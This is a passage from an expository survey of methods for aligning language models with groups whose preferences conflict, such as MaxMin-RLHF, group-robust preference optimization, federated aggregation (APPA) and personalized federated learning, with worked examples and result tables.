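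### What a single reward model costs a group

MaxMin-RLHF starts from a claim that ordinary RLHF must underserve a minority. Chakraborty and colleagues define a group's alignment gap using that group's own reward. It is the score of the best possible model for the group, after subtracting the KL penalty, minus the score of the model that ordinary RLHF produces. They derive a lower bound on this gap:

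$$\text{Gap}(u) \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda_\psi}{64\,\beta^2 L_\pi D^2}\,\big[\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))\big]^2$$

(Their printed theorem omits the square on the bracket, although the proof squares the quantity it comes from.)

In the bracket, $\eta(u)$ is again the group's share of the comparisons, so a smaller share means a larger bound. The term $\epsilon$ measures how unusual the group is. It is the distance between group $u$'s choice probabilities and those of some other group $j$, minus the largest distance between $j$ and any of the remaining groups. With only two groups, nothing is subtracted. In the previous section's 80–20 example, where the majority always prefers reply A and the minority reply B, $\epsilon = 1$ for both groups. The bracket is 0.8 for the minority and 0.2 for the majority, which makes the minority's bound 16 times as large.

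The fraction in front depends on the model. The reward model scores a reply by weighting numerical features of its text, and $D$ is the largest size those features can have. $\lambda_\psi$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix, and it is zero if some combination of features never varies. A weak KL penalty (small $\beta$) increases the bound, which fits the previous section's finding that a weak penalty removes the minority's replies.

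The remaining term, $L_\pi$, makes the bound weak in practice. It equals $1/c$, where $c$ is the smallest probability the model gives to any reply. A language model gives nearly every possible string of words a probability close to zero, so $L_\pi$ is very large and the guaranteed gap is very small. The proof also treats the difference between two fine-tuned models' log-probabilities as the difference in their rewards divided by $\beta$, omitting the normalizing constant $Z(x)$. The theorem is therefore better evidence of which factors affect the gap than of its size.

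### Finding the groups and raising the lowest score

Most datasets don't say which group a labeler belongs to, so MaxMin-RLHF infers it with expectation-maximization, a method that alternates between guessing hidden labels and refitting models to the guesses. The developer chooses the number of groups in advance, and each group starts with its own reward model. The method then assigns every labeler to the reward model that makes their choices most probable. If one model gives a labeler's three choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, their product is 0.224. If another gives 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, the product is 0.108, so the labeler joins the first group. Each reward model then trains on the comparisons from its assigned labelers, and the two steps repeat until the assignments settle.

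The language model then trains toward

$$\max_\pi\ \min_u\ \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]$$

In each round the algorithm calculates every group's average reward, picks the group with the lowest, and updates the model to raise that group's reward. The update uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that makes high-scoring replies more likely in small steps.

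In the 80–20 case, suppose people score their preferred reply 1 and the other 0, and that there is no KL penalty. If the model gives reply A with probability $p$, the majority's average score is $p$ and the minority's is $1-p$. The lower of the two is highest at $p = 0.5$, so the model learns to give each reply half the time. Both groups then average 0.5, whereas always giving A would score 1 for the majority, 0 for the minority and 0.8 overall. If both groups scored a third reply, C, at 0.7, the model would learn to always give C. A max–min rule therefore works best when some replies are acceptable to every group.

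The rule also needs the groups' scores to be on a common scale. Comparisons don't provide one, and the published algorithm has no step that corrects for this.

### How MaxMin-RLHF performed

Chakraborty and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write film reviews. In their data, 80% of the simulated users wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF made the reviews positive but long, while MaxMin-RLHF made them positive and short. The two preferences didn't conflict, because the majority was indifferent to length and the minority to sentiment. The experiment shows that pooling can neglect a minority even when satisfying it wouldn't make the majority worse off.

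The larger experiments used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 in place of the annotators. In one pair of groups, the first wanted answers that a primary school pupil could understand, and the second wanted ones that only a PhD student in the field could follow. The researchers trained a single reward model on different mixtures of the two groups' preferences and measured how often it predicted each group's choices.

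| Majority-to-minority ratio | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

The reward model's accuracy for the minority fell by 28 points between the first row and the last, while its accuracy for the majority rose by five. Most of the fall had already happened at 2:1. Below 50%, the model predicts the minority's preferences worse than random guessing would, because it has learned the majority's preferences, which are opposed to the minority's.

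Expectation-maximization sorted all the simulated users into the right groups by its fourth round. The researchers then fine-tuned the language model and had GPT-4 compare the new model's replies with those of the original Tulu2-7B, judging by each group's preferences in turn. The table gives the new model's win rates, with the majority group first.

| Groups | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, 1:1 | Single reward, 10:1 |
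|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary / PhD-level | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
| Concise / informative | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
| Friendly / unfriendly | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF learned its reward models from evenly split users, so the 1:1 column is the fairer comparison. The second group gained eight, two and three points over that column. All three gains are positive, but their size is uncertain because the test used only 50 prompts, which gives a win rate a standard error of about seven points.

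The win rates also suggest that the groups disagreed less than their descriptions imply. If friendly and unfriendly users wanted exactly opposite things, any reply that won with one group would lose with the other, and the two win rates would add up to 100%. For MaxMin-RLHF they add up to 113%. GPT-4 was probably rewarding something that both groups wanted, such as a more useful answer. The results are from 2024 and used small models and simulated annotators, so they don't show how well the method serves real people who disagree.

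### Weighting groups by their losses

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, avoid separate reward models by starting from direct preference optimization. They calculate each group's average loss $L_g$ and train the language model to lower the highest one:

$$\min_\pi\ \max_g\ L_g(\pi) \;=\; \min_\pi\ \max_{\alpha}\ \sum_g \alpha_g L_g(\pi)$$

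The loss depends only on the gaps between replies' rewards, so adding a constant to one group's scores has no effect on it.

The algorithm keeps a weight $\alpha_g$ for each group. At every step it draws a comparison, multiplies its group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss, and rescales all the weights to sum to one. It then updates the language model in proportion to the group's new weight. It also corrects for group size, so that groups with little data don't lose influence.

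Suppose two groups of equal size start with equal weights and have losses of 0.4 and 0.8, and each round multiplies a group's weight by $e^{L/2}$, where $L$ is the group's loss. After one round the weights are 0.45 and 0.55. If the losses stayed the same for ten rounds, the second group would have 88% of the weight. In practice its loss should fall as its weight grows, which slows the shift. Ramesh and colleagues prove that if you average the models from all $T$ training steps, the averaged model's worst-group loss approaches the lowest achievable value, with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$. The proof requires a convex loss, which is possible when fine-tuning only a model's last layer but generally not when fine-tuning the whole network.

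Tests on Gemma-2B used survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each question, each country's most popular answer counted as the preferred reply and another answer, picked at random, as the rejected one. The method lowered the loss of the worst-served country, raised its accuracy, and narrowed the differences among countries. It did this by giving more weight to two countries whose answers the model had predicted poorly even before preference training. The data came from real respondents, but this way of building comparisons treats a country where 55% chose an answer as if everyone had, so minorities within countries had no influence.

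In simulations, the researchers compared their method with giving small groups more weight. Reweighting by size helped when the groups differed only in size, but it did nothing when equal-sized groups had different preferences, because there was no size difference to correct. The researchers say their own method offers no significant advantage over ordinary training when groups are balanced and equally hard to learn.

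The method includes the group's name in the prompt, so the model can give Japanese and Nigerian users different answers, and opposite labels no longer conflict directly. The method then protects against the model learning one group's preferences well and another's badly because their data differ in amount or difficulty.

### Judging each group by its own past scores

In *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026), Wang, Peters and colleagues at Apple change a different part of training. They start from Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common reinforcement learning method in which the "group" is a batch of replies to one prompt, not a set of people. (Researchers abbreviate both this method and Group Robust Preference Optimization as GRPO.) The method scores each reply, subtracts the batch's mean score, and divides by the batch's standard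 deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines whether training makes a reply more or less likely.

The personalized version replaces the batch's statistics with the history of the user's preference group $p$:

$$A = \frac{R - \mu_p}{\sigma_p}$$

where $R$ is the reply's score, and $\mu_p$ and $\sigma_p$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the scores that the group's replies have received so far.

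Suppose replies to a majority group score about 0.8 on average and replies to a minority group about 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A reply to a minority user that scores 0.4 is below the running average for everyone, which might be 0.7, so training against that average would make the reply less likely. But it is one standard deviation above the minority group's own average, so training against that average makes it more likely.

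The main test used MovieLens, a dataset of real people's film histories. The model, Qwen3-8B, had to pick from a short list the film a user watched next. The researchers clustered users by profile and measured the gap in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served clusters.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap between best and worst clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Group Relative Policy Optimization | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
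| Same, normalized by cluster within each batch | 73.7% | 11.2 points |
| Variational preference learning | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
| Personalized version | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

The personalized version raised accuracy by almost four points over the ordinary method and narrowed the gap by about one point. These gains disappeared when the researchers assigned users to clusters at random, so they depended on meaningful groups. Variational preference learning, which infers a hidden description of each user's preferences, was nearly as accurate as the personalized version, but its gap was twice as large.

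This method keeps low scores from reducing the influence of groups that are hard to please, but it doesn't maximize the worst-group score. It also provides the model with information about the user's preferences, so the model doesn't have to give everyone the same answer.

### Combining scores without sharing data

MaxMin-RLHF, Group Robust Preference Optimization and Apple's personalized method all train on preference data gathered in one place. In three papers, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki developed a federated alternative that fine-tunes a model to predict survey answers.

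The groups first need a way to score answers. In *PluralLLM*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) train a small model that predicts how a group would answer a question from some of its other answers. Each country trains a copy on its own answers to Pew Research Center surveys, and a server combines the copies using FedAvg. They trained on 60% of the countries and tested on the rest. The federated predictor matched the unseen countries' answers about 4% better than one trained centrally, and it converged in 46% fewer rounds (634 instead of 1,180). It did not use less computation, because each country made six training passes per federated round.

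Fine-tuning the language model then works as follows:

1. The server's model reads a survey question, such as one about whether Germany has too much influence in the European Union, and gives a probability for each answer.
2. Each group's predictor, which no longer changes, estimates how that group's members would answer.
3. Each group returns a score between 0 and 1 for how closely the two sets of probabilities match.
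4. The server combines the groups' scores into one reward and updates the model by PPO.

In the fourth step, the server can average the scores or take the lowest. Alpha aggregation, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2024, includes both as special cases:

$$\text{Agg}_\alpha(r) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N e^{\alpha r_i}\Big)$$

As $\alpha$ approaches zero, this becomes the average. A very negative $\alpha$ gives the lowest score and a very large positive one gives the highest.

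Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, replace the single $\alpha$ with a weight for each group that changes during training. The server keeps a running history $h_g$ of each group's average score $\bar r_g$, and gives more weight to groups with poor histories:

$$h_g \leftarrow 0.8\,h_g + 0.2\,\bar r_g, \qquad \alpha_g = \frac{e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}}{\sum_{k} e^{(1-h_k)/0.1}}$$

The combined reward is

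$$\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_g e^{\alpha_g r_g}\Big)$$

unless the groups' scores are already nearly equal, in which case the server uses a plain average. To decide, it calculates a fairness index. For each answer it divides the standard deviation of the groups' scores by their mean, squares the result, adds one, and takes the reciprocal. It then averages over the batch. Identical scores give an index of 1, and the server switches to the plain average at 0.99.

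Take three groups with histories of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60. Their weights come to 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Suppose the model has produced three answers:

| Answer | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average | Minimum | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.200 |
| Y | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.211 |
| Z | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.237 |

The fairness index is 0.97, so the adaptive weights apply. Averaging ranks X above Y, while APPA and the minimum rule rank Y above X because Y is better for the third group. The minimum rule also ranks Y above Z, even though Y gives the third group only 0.01 more than Z does and gives the first group 0.35 less and the second 0.25 less. APPA ranks Z highest because it gives the better-served groups less weight without ignoring them. After this batch, the third group's history falls from 0.60 to 0.593, and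 its weight rises from 0.67 to 0.69.

APPA doesn't always favor the group that is behind. Every $\alpha_g$ is positive, and in alpha aggregation a positive $\alpha$ favors the highest-scoring group. Only the differences between the weights protect lagging groups, and these are small when groups have similar histories. If two groups have histories of 0.700 and 0.704 and currently score 0.2 and 0.9, the second group has about 57% of the influence on the update. Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that extra influence for lagging groups is common but "not guaranteed for every rollout".

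### Average and worst-group scores

In December 2025, Srewa and colleagues compared an early version of the adaptive rule with the average, minimum and maximum rules in the study of countries described in the opening section. Several of the results were nearly tied. When they trained Gemma-2B on one distance measure, where lower is better, the adaptive, minimum and average rules all reached 0.05 on average and 0.06 for the worst-served country. One likely reason is that the early version switched to plain averaging once the fairness index reached 0.9. On this measure the index was already 0.98 before reinforcement learning began, so the adaptive rule was probably just averaging for most of the training.

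The 2026 experiments raised the threshold to 0.99 and used three models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters. They added OpinionQA, a set of surveys of US groups such as Protestants, conservatives and people from the South. The table gives the average score and then the worst-group score, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Survey groups and model | Average rule | Minimum rule | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, Gemma-2-2B | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.861 / 0.843 |
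| Countries, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.826 / 0.802 | 0.826 / 0.801 | 0.848 / 0.834 |
| Countries, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.726 / 0.706 | 0.810 / 0.786 | 0.824 / 0.809 |
| US groups, Gemma-2-2B | 0.860 / 0.823 | 0.858 / 0.828 | 0.872 / 0.842 |
| US groups, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.859 / 0.824 | 0.856 / 0.811 | 0.872 / 0.841 |

APPA did best on both measures in every case but one, usually by one to four points. The exception was Qwen3-0.6B on the US groups, where the minimum rule reached an average of 0.823 and APPA only 0.780. Srewa and colleagues suggest that the smallest model responded too weakly to the training signal for the adaptive weights to have much effect. The result also shows that the minimum rule doesn't always sacrifice the average.

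The minimum rule didn't produce the best worst-group scores. This can happen because the rule doesn't maximize the score reported in the table. It takes the lowest group score on each question, so it may protect Egypt on one question and Canada on the next. The worst-group score is the lowest of the groups' average scores over all questions.

The paper's largest gain over averaging is a 28% improvement in the worst-group score, on a harder task in which Gemma-2-2B had to rank the answers for the countries. Averaging scored 0.359 for the worst-served country and APPA scored 0.461. But the model had scored 0.434 before any fine-tuning. A first stage of training, on the single most popular answer to each question, cut this to 0.329, and reinforcement learning with averaging recovered only part of the loss. Most of APPA's lead over averaging therefore comes from recovering the rest of that loss.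 When the models ranked answers for the US groups, the minimum rule gave slightly better worst-group scores than APPA on two of the three models.

### Equal scores from a model that matches nobody

The federated experiments use a prompt about what "a typical group" would choose, without naming one. The model therefore gives one set of probabilities for all groups, which can only be a compromise where they disagree.

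Suppose 80% of one country answers yes to a question and 80% of another answers no. A model that gives each answer a 50% chance scores 0.93 with both countries on the measure used for the country surveys. Its fairness index is a perfect 1, although it reflects neither country's majority view. A model that matched the first country's answers would score 1.00 with that country and 0.72 with the other, so its average and minimum would both be lower. A high and equal score is therefore weak evidence that a model serves either group.

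A model can also serve groups equally by serving them all somewhat badly. When Gemma-2-2B predicted the countries' answers after only the first stage of training, on majority answers, the worst-served country's score was just 0.007 below the average, compared with 0.018 under APPA. But the average was 0.786, compared with APPA's 0.861, so a developer who looked only at the difference between groups would choose the worse model.

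Defenders can answer that people sometimes need a compromise. A public body that publishes one text can't give each reader a different version, and a text equally far from every group's preferences may be easier to justify than one that matches the largest group's. The max–min rule also finds replies that suit everyone where they exist, like the short, positive film reviews. Where none exist and the model can know who is asking, a developer can name the group in the prompt, as Ramesh and colleagues do. The model can then answer each group differently, and the max–min rule only determines how much of the training effort each group gets.

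### Predictions in place of people

In both training and the final tests, APPA's scores measure agreement with PluralLLM's predictions rather than with people's answers, so errors in those predictions could hide the problem the method is meant to solve. PluralLLM gives countries with more data more weight in training, so it may predict that a country with little data resembles the others more than it does. The language model would then easily score well for that country, even if its answers didn't match what people there prefer.

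Srewa and colleagues use predicted answers because each country answered only some of the survey questions. The predictor also takes real answers from the group as input, which should limit how far its predictions drift toward other groups' answers. These are good reasons to train on predictions but weaker reasons to test on them. Many questions have real answers from a given country, and scoring the finished model on those alone would show how much the predictions affect the results.

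The surveys may also be an easy test. Srewa and colleagues say that the country data "may be relatively conducive to cross-group alignment" and call for tests on preferences that conflict more. The final scores are consistent with this. Even under plain averaging, the worst-served country's score was within 0.03 of the average.

### Noisy, small and extreme groups

A group can have a high loss because the model neglects it or because its choices are unpredictable, and a rule based only on the loss treats both cases the same way. Mohri and colleagues use an example to show the advantage of their method, but it also shows this weakness. One group always chooses answer A, and another of equal size chooses between A and B at random. A pooled model predicts A with 75% probability, which gives the first group a loss of 0.29 and the second a loss of 0.84. The worst-case rule lowers that probability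 to 50%, which gives both groups a loss of 0.69.

The first group's loss rises by 0.41, while the second group's falls by 0.14. No model could reduce the second group's loss below 0.69, because its labels are as unpredictable as coin flips. If its members were careless labelers with no real preference, the rule would have made the model worse for the first group, which has a clear preference, in order to fit random labels.

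A better measure takes each group's loss and subtracts the loss it would have under its own best model. In this example, the loss under the best model is 0 for the first group and 0.69 for the second. Minimizing the larger of the two differences gives a prediction of 80%, which makes each group's loss 0.22 higher than under its own best model. The random group no longer controls the outcome. This measure is close to the test for negative transfer and has the same difficulty with small groups, because a developer can't estimate the best model for a group that has supplied only ten comparisons.

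Small groups cause problems even when their members are careful. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) notes that the guarantees for agnostic federated learning depend on how many examples the smallest client has, so they are loose when clients have only a few hundred each. A handful of odd labels can make a tiny group look badly served, and a strict max–min rule then adjusts the whole model to serve that group better. Mohri and colleagues suggest merging many clients into larger clusters, which gives more reliable estimates but can hide a minority inside a cluster.

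A group with extreme preferences raises a different problem, because those preferences may be consistent. If the group strongly dislikes every reply that the others find acceptable, it remains the worst served, so training keeps prioritizing it regardless of its size. Its members also have a reason to exaggerate their dislike.

Softer rules limit this power. A developer can use a moderate $q$ in q-fair federated learning, cap the weight that any group can have, or use the setting that Ramesh and colleagues provide for balancing worst-group performance against the average. Each of these gives up some protection for a neglected minority to limit the influence of an unreasonable one. Ramesh and colleagues leave how to choose that setting to future work. Losses and scores alone can't determine it, because they can be the same for a group with a legitimate complaint and a group that nothing reasonable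 would satisfy.

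## A shared model adapted to each group

Under a strict max–min rule, one unreasonable group can make replies worse for everybody, because all the groups share one model. If each group has its own version, a group with extreme preferences mostly affects its own replies. A religious user can also get a faith-affirming reply without any secular user getting one. Training a separate model for each group would achieve this too, but a group with ten comparisons can't train a useful model from its own data. Developers can instead share most of the model among the groups and let a small part differ.

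### The case for personalized preferences

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that pooled training serves an "average user" who "represents no real person particularly well", and so produces replies that "partially satisfy everyone while fully satisfying no one".

In one of Gârbacea's examples, 60% of annotators like direct replies and 40% like careful caveats, so the model learns to be direct. But people differ in many ways at once, and the same person can be in the minority on formality, detail and style. If three such preferences each split 60–40 independently, only 22% of people (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) are in the majority on all three, and a model that follows the majority each time gives the other 78% something they didn't want.

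Gârbacea also claims that personalization helps people with minority preferences without making anyone else worse off. This is plausible in the example of the grieving user, since a secular user loses nothing when a religious user reads a different reply. As evidence of the benefits, Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% on LaMP, a benchmark for personalized language models. Those gains show that knowing a user's history helps, but they don't measure how well a model serves groups that want opposite things.

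The paper answers six objections. One reply mentions adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a model.

| Objection | Gârbacea's reply |
|---|---|
| Today's chatbots already serve hundreds of millions of people well. | High overall satisfaction hides the users whose preferences differ from the majority's. |
| Personal models need too much computing power and data. | Adapters are cheap, and some methods learn from a few examples. |
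| If everyone's model behaves differently, nobody can audit it or hold it to a shared standard. | Developers can personalize within limits that are the same for everyone. |
| A model that knows its user well can manipulate that user. | Steering everyone toward the majority's norms is also manipulation. |
| Preferences are too unstable to learn from. | Some are stable and others depend on context, so models should treat them differently. |
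| Developers should improve basic abilities first. | A reply at the wrong level for its reader is already a failure of performance. |

The reply about manipulation is the weakest. Gârbacea concedes that a model with a detailed profile could tailor its persuasion to one person's emotional vulnerabilities. A pooled model has no such profile, so the two models aren't equally dangerous just because both influence people.

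The reply about shared standards relies on what Gârbacea calls "bounded personalization", which sorts a model's behavior by whom it affects. Developers can freely adapt things that mainly affect the user, such as tone, length and technical level. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection against harm to other people stay the same for everyone. A middle category covers value-laden topics, vulnerable users and emotional conversations, where Gârbacea would allow adaptation only with safeguards, such as letting users see and correct what the model has inferred about them. The grieving user falls into this middle category, so a faith-affirming reply is acceptable with those safeguards.

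Groups can also disagree about where the limits should be. When a parent asks how strictly to punish a child, one group may see a private family choice and another may see harm to a third party. Gârbacea wants society to set such limits through open deliberation that people can contest, as it does with laws. Bounded personalization leaves fewer questions that need a common answer, but each limit applies to everyone, so setting it still requires a rule for combining conflicting preferences, such as summing or max–min.

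### Combining a group's own model with the shared one

Researchers in personalized federated learning had already built several ways to share part of a model. An invented example helps to compare them. Five groups compare two condolence messages on a scale from −5 (strongly prefer the secular one) to +5 (strongly prefer the faith-affirming one). Four secular groups average −2. The fifth group is religious and has only ten ratings, which average +3. A single model that counts the groups equally predicts −1 for everyone, which wrongly implies that the religious group prefers the secular message.

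Deng, Kamani and Mahdavi (2020), in *Adaptive Personalized Federated Learning*, propose a method called APFL that mixes two sets of weights. The server trains a shared model $w$ in the usual way. Each client $i$ also trains private weights $v$, chosen so that the mixture of the two fits its own data:

$$\min_{v}\ f_i\big(\alpha_i v + (1-\alpha_i)\,w\big)$$

Here $f_i$ is the client's loss, and $\alpha_i$ is the share of the mixture that comes from its private weights. Deng and colleagues prove an upper bound on the mixture's error that has the form

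$$2(1-\alpha_i)^2 A + 2\alpha_i^2 B$$

The quantity $A$ grows with the distance between the client's data and everyone's data, and $B$ shrinks as the client collects more data. The bound is lowest at $\alpha_i = A/(A+B)$. If the religious group has $A = 0.6$ and $B = 1.8$, its private weights should make up a quarter of the mixture. If more ratings reduce $B$ to 0.2, that share should rise to three quarters. In practice nobody knows the distance between the data distributions, so APFL adjusts $\alpha_i$ by gradient descent during training.

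The shared model can easily lose its influence on the mixture, because APFL trains $v$ inside the mixture. With $\alpha_i = 0.5$ and a shared value of −1, the best-fitting $v$ for the religious group is +7, since half of −1 plus half of +7 is the group's own +3. Averaging −1 and +3 directly would give +1. With enough training, the result for the group depends only on its ten ratings. Li, Hu and colleagues (2020) note in *Ditto* that mixing methods can reduce to purely local models in this way unless something constrains them.

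Their own method adds a constraint. Each client trains a complete personal model $v_k$ but pays a penalty for moving away from the shared model $w^*$:

$$\min_{v_k}\ F_k(v_k) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|v_k - w^*\|^2$$

where $F_k$ is the client's own loss. At $\lambda = 0$ each client trains alone, and a very large $\lambda$ gives everyone the shared model. If the loss is half the squared error, the religious group's prediction is $(3 - \lambda)/(1 + \lambda)$. It equals +1 at $\lambda = 1$ and zero at $\lambda = 3$. Above 3 it turns negative, so the group's "personal" model prefers the secular reply.

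Li, Hu and colleagues work out the best $\lambda$ for a problem like this one, where each client estimates a single number. If no client is malicious, it is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\sigma^2}{n\,\tau^2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the ratings within a group, $n$ is the number of ratings the group has, and $\tau^2$ is the variance between groups. The five averages in the example have a variance of 4. If ratings within a group have a variance of 12, a group with ten ratings should use $\lambda = 0.3$, which gives the religious group a prediction of +2.1. If it had 100 ratings with the same average, $\lambda$ would fall to 0.03 and the prediction would rise to +2.9.

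This choice of $\lambda$ is best for the groups on average, and the formula assumes that their true preferences follow a bell curve around a common center. The penalty shifts predictions more for a minority far from that center. With ten ratings in every group, it moves the religious group's prediction 0.92 points toward the center and each secular group's only 0.23. In the experiments, each client set its own $\lambda$ using held-out data, but clients with fewer than four held-out examples got a fixed value, usually 1. In the example, a value of 1 would reduce the religious group's prediction to +1.

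Li, Hu and colleagues tested the method on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters sorted by writer, and CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. They repeated the FEMNIST test after giving half of the clients incorrect labels, and measured average accuracy on the rest.

| Method | FEMNIST | CelebA | FEMNIST, half of clients mislabeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each client trains alone | 62.8% | 69.2% | 62.7% |
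| One shared model | 80.4% | 91.1% | 72.7% |
| Shared model, then fine-tuned by each client | 81.5% | 91.2% | 73.4% |
| APFL | 81.1% | 91.1% | 75.0% |
| Ditto | 83.6% | 91.4% | 76.7% |

When labels were correct, training a shared model helped much more than adapting it to each group. On FEMNIST, the shared model scored about 18 points higher than models trained separately for each writer, and adapting it with Ditto added another three. But writers rarely disagree about which character is on the page, so these tests contain few conflicting labels. Adapting should matter more for groups that disagree about the same pair of replies.

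The tests also show Ditto's advantage over methods that give more weight to badly served clients. With incorrect labels on 20% of FEMNIST clients, one such method scored 63.6% on the other clients, compared with 77.3% for an ordinary shared model and 80.2% for Ditto. The weighting method kept giving more weight to the clients with incorrect labels, which no model could fit. Under Ditto, those clients still affected the shared model, but every other client had its own model that could differ from the shared one.

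Dinh, Tran and Nguyen (2020), in *Personalized Federated Learning with Moreau Envelopes*, use the same penalty in a method called pFedMe, but choose the shared model differently:

$$\min_w\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N\ \min_{\theta_i}\Big\{ f_i(\theta_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta_i - w\|^2 \Big\}$$

Ditto's shared model is the one that would serve everybody best if nobody adapted it. In pFedMe, the shared model is a reference point for the personal models $\theta_i$, and at the optimum it equals their average. In the ratings example the shared model is −1 under both methods, so the religious group gets the same result. The two shared models can differ when some clients' losses rise more steeply than others'.

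### Sharing features or sharing within a cluster

APFL, Ditto and pFedMe all give each client a complete set of personal weights. Collins, Hassani and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting Shared Representations for Personalized Federated Learning*, make the personal part much smaller. In their method, FedRep, clients share a body $\phi$ that turns an input into a few features, and each client has its own head $h_i$ that turns those features into a prediction:

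$$\min_{\phi}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\ \min_{h_i}\ f_i(h_i \circ \phi)$$

In each round, a client updates its head many times while the body stays fixed. It then updates the body and sends only the body to the server, which averages the bodies it receives.

Suppose the body has learned to detect how religious a reply is. A secular group's head multiplies that feature by −2 and a religious group's head multiplies it by +3, so each group gets its own ranking. If the secular group supplied 80% of the data, a single shared head would average the multipliers to −1. If two equal groups had exactly opposite multipliers, the average would be zero, and training a single model wouldn't reveal that the feature matters. Collins and colleagues prove more generally that, for linear models, averaging recovers at most one direction in the shared features, while separate heads can recover all of them.

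Opposite preferences can therefore help a small group. The body learns a feature from the secular groups' dislike of religious condolences, and the religious group needs that same feature, so it only has to learn the sign and size of one multiplier. In the linear case, a client that trains alone needs a number of examples proportional to $d$, the number of input dimensions, while one of $n$ clients using FedRep needs a number proportional to $d/n + \log n$. With 1,000 dimensions and 100 clients, that is about 15 instead of 1,000, ignoring constant factors. A client that joins after training needs a number proportional only to the number of features.

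Sharing a model reduces the number of examples needed from each group only if the groups use the same features. If only the religious group cares whether a prayer suits its denomination, the other groups' data won't train the shared part of the model to detect that. The model would have to learn the feature from the religious group's few examples.

Ghosh, Yin and colleagues (2020), in *An Efficient Framework for Clustered Federated Learning*, share nearly everything, but only among similar clients. In their method, IFCA, the server keeps $k$ models and sends all of them to each client. The client picks the one with the lowest loss on its own data, trains it and sends it back:

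$$\hat{j} = \arg\min_{j \in \{1,\dots,k\}} F_i(\theta_j)$$

The server then averages the models within each cluster. MaxMin-RLHF, from the previous section, uses a similar alternation to sort labelers into groups.

Suppose the server starts with two models for the five groups, one predicting −2.5 and the other 0. The secular groups pick the first, the religious group picks the second, and after training the models predict −2 and +3. But if the models start at −5 and −1, all five groups pick the second. That model stays at −1, no group ever trains the first, and the religious group gets the same wrong prediction as under pooling. The convergence proof assumes that every model starts close to a different cluster's best model, which rules this case out. In practice, Ghosh and colleagues run the training several times from random starting models.

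Small clusters are also harder to serve accurately. In their linear analysis, part of the remaining error is proportional to $1/p$, where $p$ is the smallest cluster's share of the clients. Other things being equal, that part is ten times as large when the smallest cluster has 5% of clients as when it has 50%. The developer also has to choose the number of clusters. *Your Data, My Model* (2024) ran IFCA with two clusters on simulated data that had five, and IFCA did much worse than a method that doesn't need the number of clusters as an input.

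Separate cluster models may be unnecessary if each client adapts its own copy of a shared model. Kim (2026), in *Global Federated Learning strategies for building efficient personalized models*, found that one shared starting model produced better personal reward models than several cluster models did, provided each client could fine-tune long enough.

### User embeddings and hidden preferences

Language-model researchers have adopted versions of these designs, often by giving the model extra information about the user. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) adds a user model that turns each person into an embedding, a list of numbers that the language model receives along with the prompt. Part of the embedding comes from text about the user, such as a stated preference, and the rest comes from the user's past comparisons, which can capture things the user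 never wrote down. If everyone has the same embedding, the method is ordinary RLHF. If each user gets one of a few fixed embeddings, the users form clusters, as in IFCA.

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, use a design much like FedRep's. They learn a set of shared reward functions and describe each user by how much weight to give each one:

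$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_j \lambda_{u,j}\, \phi_j(x,y)$$

A religious and a secular user can share every function $\phi_j$ and still rank two replies in opposite orders, because their weights $\lambda_{u,j}$ differ.

Variational preference learning also describes a user by a list of numbers, $z$, but treats $z$ as uncertain. An encoder takes some of the user's comparisons and returns a range of plausible values for $z$, and the reward model takes $z$ as an input. Training rewards accurate predictions of the user's choices and penalizes ranges that differ from a standard starting range, called the prior. With little data, the penalty can dominate, so that every user gets roughly the same uninformative range, a failure called posterior collapse. A developer might believe that such a model is personalized when it gives everyone the same answers.

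Koo, Kim and colleagues found this collapse when they moved the method to federated learning (*Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, ICML 2026). Their version, FedVPA-GP, makes two changes. First, each client's prior becomes a weighted mixture of other clients' ranges, and the client learns the weights. Second, the server clusters clients by their average $z$, and training pulls each client toward its cluster's reference point while keeping those points far apart.

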